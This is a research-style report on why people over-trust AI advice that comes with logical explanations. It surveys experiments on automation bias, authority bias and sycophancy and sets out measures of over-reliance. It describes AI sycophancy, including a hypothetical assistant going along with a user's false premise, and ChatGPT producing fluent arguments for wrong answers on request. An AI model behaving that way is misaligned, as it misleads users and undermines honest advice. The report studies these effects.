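# Over-trust in AI decisions that come with logical explanations: automation bias, authority bias and sycophancy

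## What the three biases are, and what counts as a logical explanation

People making decisions often follow an artificial intelligence (AI) system's advice even when the advice is wrong. In many experiments, they were more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, when the system also gave its reasons. Many researchers had expected reasons to help users catch more errors by letting them see where the reasoning failed. Three biases help explain why people followed the advice more readily: automation bias, a habit of accepting a machine's output; authority bias, a readiness to believe a claim because of who makes or endorses it; and sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

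A logical explanation can make a wrong answer look right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes sixteen people answering questions with the help of ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own). In one question, Sue puts a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after it, and the participant has to work out how many grains go on the last square. ChatGPT gave a wrong number. If a reader sees only the number, they can only accept or reject it. A derivation gives them reasoning to follow. The amount doubles every time, so the last of *n* squares holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains, and the rest is arithmetic. Each step follows from the one before, but ChatGPT had made a false assumption about the size of the board,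 which a reader who has never counted the squares on a Go board will not notice. One participant at first judged the answer correct and found the error only after checking sources.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The rice derivation is valid for a board of any size, so rechecking its steps does not show whether the board size is correct.

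### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking and to discount evidence against it. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when flight computers had begun to take over navigation and fault-finding from pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. They divided the resulting mistakes into two types. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from an automated aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the aid failed to give an alert.

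Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did. On six occasions out of a hundred, the aid failed to announce an event. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those six events, and students with it to 65%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed it 3.9 times on average, and almost a quarter followed it all six times. Those who made more errors of this kind were more likely to think that the aid was meant to do the job for them. In a second experiment, neither having a co-pilot nor seeing the word "Verify" beside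 each instruction made a difference.

The aid in that simulator produced black-box output, which is an answer given without reasons (though it may include a confidence score). Students followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Automation bias can therefore occur without an explanation, so the question is how much explanations add to it.

Only errors of commission can settle that question, because an aid that gives no alert also gives no reasons. Experiments that give people advice are also limited to errors of commission by design. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, acknowledges that its respondents always received some advice before they could act, so it could not detect errors of omission.

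### Authority bias and sycophancy

Authority bias is the tendency to believe a claim because of who or what seems to back it, regardless of its content. The best-known demonstration, the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, concerns obedience more than belief. A researcher in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65% obeyed. When an ordinary member of the public in plain clothes gave the instructions, 20% obeyed.

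A machine can have this kind of standing too. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that people may follow incorrect automated advice because they regard the system as superior to their own judgement. They also cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The second finding looks more like deference, but a wish to save work is enough to explain the first, so people can accept an AI's mistakes without treating it as an authority.

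An experimenter can isolate the effect of authority by keeping the advice constant and changing its stated source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI for some and from a human expert for others. The clinicians' accuracy did not differ between the two labels. This is evidence against machines having any special authority, but it does not show whether both labels carried weight, because neither group received the advice from a source without authority.

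Sycophancy is a bias in the AI rather than in its user. Bengio and colleagues use the word for answers that reflect a user's stated preferences at the expense of the facts, a tendency that training on human approval can encourage. The corresponding bias in the user is sycophantic reinforcement, in which a person becomes more confident in a prior belief because an AI agreed with it and gave reasons.

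*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes how an AI assistant's advice can repeat a user's own errors. Participants ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an AI assistant, and then gave a final ranking. Their first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average. For every four additional wrong items in a user's ranking, the assistant's recommendations contained about one more, and the more of the users' own errors carried over, the worse their final rankings were. These are correlations, and a language model may make some of the same errors as people even without seeing their rankings. Still, the assistant's errors were not independent of the user's, which makes its advice less valuable as a second opinion.

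An AI can reinforce a person's mistake by agreeing with it, even when the AI has not adapted its answer to that person. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, describes a study in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, the match reinforced the error. The researchers called this "false confirmation".

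Automation bias describes what a user does, whatever the cause. Authority bias is one possible cause, and sycophancy is a fault in the advice, which a careful user could still resist. All three can occur in one exchange. For example, a user might ask the rice question and add that a Go board surely has as many squares as a chessboard. The assistant goes along with this and calculates the total for 64 squares, which is sycophancy. The user trusts the calculation because the system has a reputation for being good at mathematics, which is authority bias, and doesn't check how many squares a Go board has, which is automation bias.

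### Explanations and what they explain

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because a modern model computes its answers from a very large number of learned numerical settings, which nobody can read as reasons. The field's methods produce several kinds of explanation for a decision such as a bank model's recommendation to refuse a loan.

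- Highlighted features mark the parts of the application that counted most, such as two missed payments. Yao, in a student thesis, gives LIME and SHAP as examples of the technique. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the changes. SHAP adds each feature to the possible combinations of the others and averages the shift in the output.
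- Similar examples show the loan officer earlier applicants who resembled this one and failed to repay.
- An if-then rule states a condition that the case meets: if an applicant has missed two payments in a year and has worked for less than six months, refuse.
- A chain-of-thought explanation is a step-by-step written rationale from a language model, which might go from income to monthly costs to the conclusion that the applicant cannot afford the loan.

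Researchers also classify explanations by logical form, as deductive, inductive or abductive. In this report, a "logical explanation" is any explanation that presents the AI's answer as following from stated facts, rules, examples or steps. This excludes a confidence score on its own and bare links to sources. Kim and colleagues treat such links as a separate feature of an answer. A coloured patch on an X-ray is a borderline case, because the viewer has to supply the argument linking the patch to the diagnosis.

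Chatbot users often get logical explanations even when they don't ask for them. Kim and colleagues point out that language models rarely give only an answer, and suggest this is because people prefer longer responses and developers tune the models to such preferences.

These explanations also differ in whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the AI's answer. An explanation may instead argue for the answer, giving grounds for thinking it correct that may have played no part in producing it. If the bank's model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would mention the postcode, and the loan officer could object. A well-made argument from the missed payments would hide the real reason, even if every statement in it were true. LIME and SHAP aim to give faithful explanations, though they only approximate the model. Chatbots mostly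 give arguments for their answers. Kim and colleagues observe that the supporting details do not necessarily reflect the internal process that led to the answer.

Kim and colleagues' preparation for a later experiment shows the difference. For each of twelve factual questions, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and, in a separate request, why the incorrect answer was correct. Each request produced a paragraph of argument. Three of the twelve arguments for false answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The other nine had no contradictions for a careful reader to find. When a model can argue for either answer on request, its argument is little evidence that the answer is right.

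An AI can make a correct prediction but explain it wrongly, or make a wrong prediction with a correct explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, describes work by Morrison and colleagues on both cases.

### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is whether a person actually accepts or rejects the advice. Raees and Papangelis stress that someone can express high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. The most relevant measures of over-trust therefore count how often people accept or reject advice, separately for right and wrong advice.

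Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and is measured as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice. Someone who accepts all advice, or decides by tossing a coin, has a discrimination of zero.

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Users decide 100 yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right in 80. One group sees only the AI's answers, and a comparable group sees the same answers with reasons. Because every answer is yes or no, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

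| Invented example | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20): over-reliance | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| Right advice rejected (of 80): under-reliance | 24 (30%) | 12 (15%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 68 | 76 |

The correct decisions are the right answers that users accepted plus the wrong ones that they rejected, which gives 56 + 12 = 68 in the first group and 68 + 8 = 76 in the second. The reasons improved the total score, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss that over-reliance also rose from 40% to 60% and that users became slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The score rose only because users agreed more often with an AI that is usually right. A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would do even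 better, with 80 correct.

The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only 50 of the cases and users behaved exactly as before, showing them the reasons would lower accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. Showing the reasons would make no difference to accuracy if the AI were right about 57% of the time.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out this relationship in general and also warn that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more of the advice. However, they define "over-reliance" differently: people over-rely when the share of advice they accept exceeds the share that is right. The group with reasons accepts 80 answers out of 100 from an AI that is right 80 times, so it does not over-rely by that standard, even though it accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers. Their second measure, which reflects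 these mistakes, places people's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible for the number of answers they accept, to 1, the best possible. When the invented users accept 64 answers, they could score anything from 44 to 84, so their 68 gives a quality of 0.6. When they accept 80, the range is 60 to 100, so their 76 gives only 0.4.

Agreement with a wrong answer may not be caused by the AI, since some of the users who accepted the eight wrong answers might have made the same mistakes alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where a person first gave the right answer and then changed it to match wrong advice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures automation bias in pathology the same way. Raees and Papangelis found the field evenly split, with ten of their 22 studies using the simpler count of all wrong answers accepted and ten using the stricter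 one. The stricter count requires people to answer before they see the advice, which few working situations do. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that answering early may also anchor people to their initial answer. The simpler count is still fair for comparing explanations as long as participants are randomly assigned to see them or not, because unaided mistakes should then be about equally common in both groups.

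Real participants showed the same kind of split in Skitka's flight simulator study. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89% of the 100 events, compared with 84% for students without it, even though those with the aid missed far more of the six events on which it failed.

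## Theories of why stated reasons raise trust

Skitka's students followed an aid that gave no reasons, so a theory of why reasons raise trust has to explain why they add to the trust people already place in machines. Researchers have proposed that users may take a good explanation as a sign of a good answer, defer to the machine as an authority, trust text more when it is easy to read, skip a check that takes too much effort, or feel that the decision is no longer theirs. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, making explanations easier to check should help people who find checking too much work, but it may do little for people who think the machine knows better than they do.

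### Explanation quality as a signal

People can often judge an answer by its explanation, because someone who doesn't know a subject well hesitates, hedges and leaves gaps. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that this habit misleads people who use a language model, because the model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. One of their examples is the explanation that ST-segment elevation, a change in a heart tracing, indicates a shortage of blood to the heart muscle and so fits a heart attack. That explanation sounds just as authoritative when the patient has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can produce the same signs.

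Khanna and colleagues express the idea with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A doctor begins with a probability for each of *n* possible diagnoses. The AI then recommends one of them, to which the doctor had given the probability *p*. The AI is right with probability μ (the Greek letter mu), and when it errs it is equally likely to name any of the *n* − 1 wrong diagnoses. Once the doctor has read the explanation, the probability of the recommended diagnosis becomes:

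*p* · μ · exp(λ·q(e)) ÷ [ *p* · μ · exp(λ·q(e)) + (1 − *p*) · (1 − μ) / (*n* − 1) ]

The new element is exp(λ·q(e)), the persuasiveness weight.

- *e* is the explanation, and q(e) is how good it seems to the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that stands for how easily explanations sway this doctor.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns 0 into 1 and any positive number into something greater than 1.

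Without an explanation, the weight is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. With an explanation, the weight multiplies only the term for the recommended diagnosis, which has the same effect as overestimating the AI's accuracy.

For example, a doctor might be 75% sure of the first of two possible diagnoses when the AI recommends the second. If the doctor credits the AI with its true accuracy in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, 73%, the AI's answer scores 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.1825 and the doctor's scores 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.2025. The doctor's share of the total is 0.2025 ÷ 0.385, or about 53%, so the doctor keeps the original diagnosis. If a persuasive explanation makes the AI seem 79% accurate, the scores become 0.1975 for the AI's answer and 0.1575 for the doctor's. The doctor's share falls to about 44%, and the doctor switches. A persuasiveness weight of about 1.39, or a λ·q(e) of about 0.33,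 is enough to cause this change.

With two options, the doctor switches whenever the AI's apparent accuracy is higher than the doctor's own confidence. The explanation in this example changes the decisions only of doctors who are between 73% and 79% sure. With or without it, a doctor who is 90% sure keeps the first diagnosis and one who is 60% sure gives it up. If the doctor's 75% is a fair estimate, then in a hundred disagreements the doctor is right about 53 times and the AI about 47 times. Doctors who always switch therefore get only about six fewer diagnoses right overall, but they are now wrong in all 53 cases where the AI is wrong.

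The 79% is close to a figure from Khanna and colleagues, who used Bayes' rule to infer how accurate medical students must have thought the AI was from how far they moved towards its wrong advice. The inferred accuracy was 79.2% for students who saw explanations and 75.8% for those who didn't. Students thus overrated the AI's wrong advice even without explanations, and the explanations account for only about half of the excess over 73%. A doctor who is 75% sure would also narrowly switch at 75.8%.

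Two of the model's assumptions are open to question. Khanna and colleagues point out that the AI composes its explanation from what it has observed, without access to the truth, and they infer that explanations of right and wrong answers are equally good on average. This doesn't follow, because difficult cases may produce both more errors and weaker explanations, and a weak explanation would then be a useful warning. Some of the arguments that Kim and colleagues collected from ChatGPT contained such a warning, because they contradicted themselves. The second assumption is that a bad explanation never lowers trust. Because λ is positive and q(e) is never negative, the weight cannot fall below 1, so even the worst explanation leaves the AI's standing unchanged. The model therefore excludes readers who see a blunder in the reasoning and trust the answer less, which is the response that designers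 of explainable AI were hoping for.

If the account is right, reasons should make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct, and should make people more confident even when they end up wrong. The account also implies that users respond to the content of an explanation, so a visibly poor one should persuade less than a good one from the same source.

An early experiment supports the last point. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated system and saw three kinds of explanation: a trace, which lists the steps the program took; a justification, which gives the grounds for those steps; and a strategy, which sets out the program's overall plan for solving the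 problem. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most. Of the three, a trace is the closest to a faithful explanation because it records what the program did, while a justification is an argument that the program was right to do it. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where people cannot readily verify a decision. Those are also the fields where a persuasive argument for a wrong answer does the most harm.

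### The authority of the machine

All the explanations in Ye and Johnson's experiment came from the same system, so its authority cannot explain why one kind worked better than another. Authority could still explain why the auditors took the system seriously. People may believe a computer's reasoning because they think computers have no moods or favourites and are not careless.

*Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports how 84 people assessed advice from expert systems and human advisers. Participants considered the expert systems more objective and rational than the humans, even when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and displayed as if-then rules. The second result suggests that a logical format and a machine source can reinforce each other, perhaps because people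 associate rules with computers. But these are opinions about the advice and the problem, and a person who considers a computer objective can still reject its recommendation.

The authority account also needs an extra assumption to explain why stated reasons raise trust. If people defer to a machine because it is a machine, they should follow its answers just as readily without reasons. Reasons can add to its authority only if they make it look more expert, as technical vocabulary or a neat set of rules might. The account would then predict that an explanation too difficult for the user to follow could raise trust as much as a clear one, or more. It also predicts that the same text will persuade people more when it comes from a source with higher standing.

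### Fluency, coherence and the feeling of understanding

A user may also respond to an explanation without evaluating its content or its source. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish careful reading from reliance on simple cues. TheorizeIt's *Elaboration likelihood model*, a reference page on one such theory, lists three causes of attitude change: argument quality, peripheral cues and the likelihood that a person will think the message through. Argument quality determines the outcome if people are motivated and able to scrutinise the message, according to *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002). Otherwise people rely on the cues, and an explanation provides many, such as its length, confident tone and mere presence.

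Fluency, the ease with which people take in text, is one such cue. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. Language models produce grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject, so their wrong answers benefit from fluency as much as their right ones.

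Coherence can mislead in a similar way. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the story more coherent but less likely to be true. Steps in an argument can have the same effect. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 77%, yet a reader may find the full chain more convincing than any one step.

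An explanation can also make users think they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their study, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken familiarity with the device for knowledge of its mechanism. Reading an AI's explanation is similar, because following each sentence feels like understanding the case. ChatGPT's rice calculation could leave this feeling in a reader who has never thought about the size of the board. If this illusion is at work, users who have to restate the AI's reasoning in their own words should become less sure of it.

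Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, applied the elaboration likelihood model to people who received wrong advice from an expert system. Thirty-six participants agreed with it every time, and thirty-five disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system. Their poorer recall is good evidence that they read less closely, because it doesn't rely on self-report. Why they did so is less clear. They might have trusted the computer from the start, found its text smooth, or not wanted to work hard. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, because participants' own choices determined which group they were in.

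In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that both overly technical and simplistic explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Both results make sense if users rely on cues, because a technical explanation can pass for expertise and a simple one can make users feel that there is nothing left to understand.

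If users infer accuracy from the quality of an explanation, as in the quality account, a poor argument should raise reliance much less than a good one. In the shortcut account, users respond to an explanation's length, tone and mere presence, so even an almost empty argument could raise reliance. Experiments with empty explanations can test this difference.

### The cost of checking

Some researchers think people choose when to use mental shortcuts to save effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that human cognition does not make over-reliance unavoidable. They point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, where a mistake would have serious consequences, and that they correct a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them, where the mistake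 is easy to spot.

In their cost-benefit account, users choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of its explanation. People weigh the costs of each strategy, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as money or the satisfaction of getting the answer right. They often do this without being aware of it, and adopt the strategy that seems to offer the best balance. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer easy enough compared with the alternatives.

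Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients with a calorie figure for each. Checking the total meant estimating the calories in every ingredient, which was as hard as estimating the meal. Explanations in such tasks give users more to read without helping them find mistakes faster.

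Three predictions follow from this account. Explanations should reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks, provided they stay easy to check, because doing the task alone becomes less attractive. Explanations that are easier to understand should reduce it more than difficult ones. A larger reward for correct answers should also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes, in which a user can see whether a suggested route runs into a wall.

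Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, had already used similar reasoning to argue that users would ignore an explanation that took too much effort to get. A chatbot removes that effort by printing its reasons under the answer. Checking those reasons still takes effort, and Romeo and Conti cite earlier work in which undue trust grew as it became harder to confirm that an automated system was performing correctly.

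A rough calculation connects the cost-benefit account with the persuasiveness model. Suppose a wrong decision costs the user a dollar and a check would catch every error. If the AI seems to be wrong 27% of the time, a check is worth 27 cents on average, and the user should check whenever the effort feels like less than that. An explanation that makes the AI seem 79% accurate lowers the apparent error rate to 21% and the value of a check to 21 cents. It must therefore cut the effort of checking by more than a fifth to make the user more willing to check. An explanation that is persuasive and hard to verify will discourage checking, both by making a check seem less valuable and by keeping the effort high.

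Logical explanations can also make part of an answer easier to check, but not the part that needs checking. The rice derivation, for example, helps readers confirm the doubling but not the size of the board.

The cost-benefit account and the shortcut account can be difficult to separate, because under both, people accept advice without reading it closely. They differ in how much incentives should matter. Higher stakes or easier checks should change people's behaviour if they choose how much effort to make, but should have less effect if fluency and the feeling of understanding work automatically. The idea of a strategic choice also has a difficulty, because users can weigh the value of a check only if they realise that something needs checking, and someone under the illusion of explanatory depth may not.

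### Shifted responsibility

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that giving reasons can change who seems to be making the decision. An answer without reasons looks like the output of a tool, which a person has to interpret. Once users can see what the AI considered and how it weighed those considerations, it looks more like a decision-maker, and they may assign it part of the responsibility for the outcome. The paper connects this to research on accountability, which finds that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. A user who thinks the AI is responsible feels less of this pressure and leaves more of the work to it, much as people in a group make less effort when they expect others to contribute.

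The researchers tested the argument with 200 people who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made their own judgement, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce mistakes that people might spot. They counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, which is the stricter measure of over-reliance.

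Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. This perception was directly associated with giving up correct judgements less often. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both of these were associated with giving up correct judgements more often. These associations could offset each other, so an experiment that compared only overall over-reliance with and without explanations could find little difference.

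The evidence for responsibility as a cause is weaker than the evidence that explanations changed perceived transparency. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but participants rated their trust and the AI's responsibility in a survey after the twelve judgements. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might well rate it as responsible simply because it was. The link that Skitka found between students' errors and their view of the aid's role leaves the same uncertainty. A stronger test would vary responsibility directly, for example by telling some users that they will have to defend their decisions. If the account is correct, explanations should increase over-reliance less among those users.

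### Separating authority from content

Researchers can separate the effect of authority from the effect of content by changing only the stated source of a text. If they also present the advice with and without its argument, they can see how the reasons affect trust for each stated source.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, made both comparisons in an experiment on moral advice. They asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for each side in reply to differently worded versions of the same question. Some participants saw the full answer, while others saw only the sentence of advice, with the argument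 removed. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. These are the shares of the 1,269 participants who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Stated source and text | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, advice only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, advice only | 78% | 19% |

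The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 points, but neither the label nor the argument had a significant effect. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice that offers an escape from a dilemma. This fits the idea that advice shifts responsibility, but not the claim that the reasons shift it, since a single sentence without reasons worked just as well.

The labels did affect participants' ratings. Among those who followed advice with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its source lower for moral authority than the others did (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but rated the identical advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Participants in Dijkstra and colleagues' study also thought better of the same argumentation when it came from a computer. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept the advice first and find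 reasons for it afterwards. If so, questionnaires about a source's authority are a poor way to find out whether that authority made people follow the advice.

These results are evidence against large effects of authority or argument in this dilemma, but they don't rule out smaller ones. Each comparison between advice with and without its argument had roughly 150 to 170 people per group, too few to reliably detect a five-point difference. The title "moral advisor" also carries authority of its own. Because the dilemma has no agreed answer, the results can't show whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice.

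*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of design for a task with right answers. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with written advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Some X-rays also had marks showing where the problem was. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical physician from outside radiology had an 85% chance of a correct diagnosis with advice attributed to a radiologist and no marks. Changing the label to AI raised this to about 92%, adding the marks raised it to about 93%, and doing both raised it to about 94%. The AI label and the marks each seemed to help mainly when the other was missing, although this overlap could be due to chance. The label's effect could also be due to chance when the researchers compared averages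 separately for radiologists and other physicians. Because all of the advice was correct, the experiment can show that a label or a mark makes people follow good advice, but not that it causes over-trust.

In the group's earlier experiment with wrong advice, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), participants could rate the AI's advice as lower in quality than the human's and still follow both equally. This result and those of Krügel and colleagues make it doubtful that people generally defer more to an AI than to a human expert. Comparing the AI and the expert with a source that has no authority, such as a first-year student, would show whether people defer to both.

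Most studies that attribute over-reliance to authority do not compare sources. They observe that people follow a machine and infer that they regard it as an authority. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found eleven studies that assessed users' attitudes towards AI, only three of which did so by comparing acceptance of AI and human advice. In the usual experiment on explanations, everyone sees advice from the same AI, but only some people see reasons for it. Because the source is the same for both groups, it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Authority could explain the difference only if the reasons made the AI seem more expert, and establishing that would require varying the source as well.

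## Online experiments comparing AI answers with and without explanations

Researchers often run experiments on AI explanations online, with participants recruited through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. These participants, known as crowdworkers, are paid for short tasks. In the usual design, each participant judges a series of cases, such as whether a person has a high income based on a table of facts, and sees an AI's answer to each one. The researchers randomly choose which participants also see an explanation. They know the right answers and include some wrong advice, so they can compare how often the two groups accept right and wrong advice.

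The AI's accuracy heavily affects what such an experiment can show. Early results seemed to favour explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time. In that setting, explanations could raise scores just by making people agree with the AI more often.

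Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The explanations were highlighted words in the reviews and written arguments for the law school questions. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than the confidence score did.

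Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), found no clear benefit or harm from explaining an AI's predictions. They asked 300 crowdworkers to judge 50 cases each, predicting either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an if-then rule that explained it. The predictions made people more accurate about incomes, for which the AI was right 84% of the time, but not about defendants, for whom it was right 69% of the time. Adding the rule did not significantly change participants' accuracy, or the partial ability they showed to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

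### Higher scores with no less over-reliance

Vered, Livni and colleagues ran two experiments for *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), with 296 and 424 participants according to Romeo and Conti. One used a new version of Coloured Trails, a negotiation game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board, and the other used a simulated radiology task. They tested several forms of explanation, some about a single recommendation and some about how the system worked in general.

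Explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet participants worked faster, often made more accurate decisions, and did not find the work more demanding. Accuracy and over-reliance can both rise when people agree more often with an aid that is usually right. It is unclear whether participants worked faster because explanations helped them reach a sound judgement sooner or because explanations persuaded them to stop checking sooner. But if explanations had mainly helped them judge the advice, over-reliance should have fallen.

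In their used-car experiment, Matschak and colleagues made the AI wrong half of the time, so agreeing with it gave participants no advantage. Of the 200 participants, 102 saw explanations and 98 did not. None of them learned during the experiment which answers were right. The researchers counted the correct answers that participants gave up for wrong advice and the wrong answers that they corrected by following right advice.

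The paper reports averages for all participants and correlations with seeing an explanation, and these are enough to work out approximate averages for the two groups:

| Changes per person over twelve cars | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Net change in right answers | −0.29 | −0.50 |

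On average, both groups would have done better to ignore the AI. The group with explanations gave up about a third more right answers than the other group, but this is weak evidence that explanations do harm, because a difference at least this large would turn up in about one in seven experiments even if explanations had no effect.

Matschak and colleagues' main finding was that perceived transparency had opposing associations with giving up right answers. It was associated with giving up more of them through trust (+0.211) and through responsibility (+0.217), but with giving up fewer after allowing for both (−0.255). The total association was +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers overall.

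These figures describe perceived transparency, not the explanations themselves. Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly (coefficient 0.192). Multiplying this by 0.173 gives about 0.03, so very little of any effect of explanations on over-reliance can have come through perceived transparency. The researchers emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful changes of mind but not helpful ones. However, perceived transparency had practically the same overall association with helpful changes (0.174) as with harmful ones, so people who thought they understood the AI followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

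### Reasons written to persuade

Unlike SHAP, language models write their reasons as prose, and developers can instruct them to be more or less persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive reasons lead to worse decisions. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain amount. It was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters for incomes.

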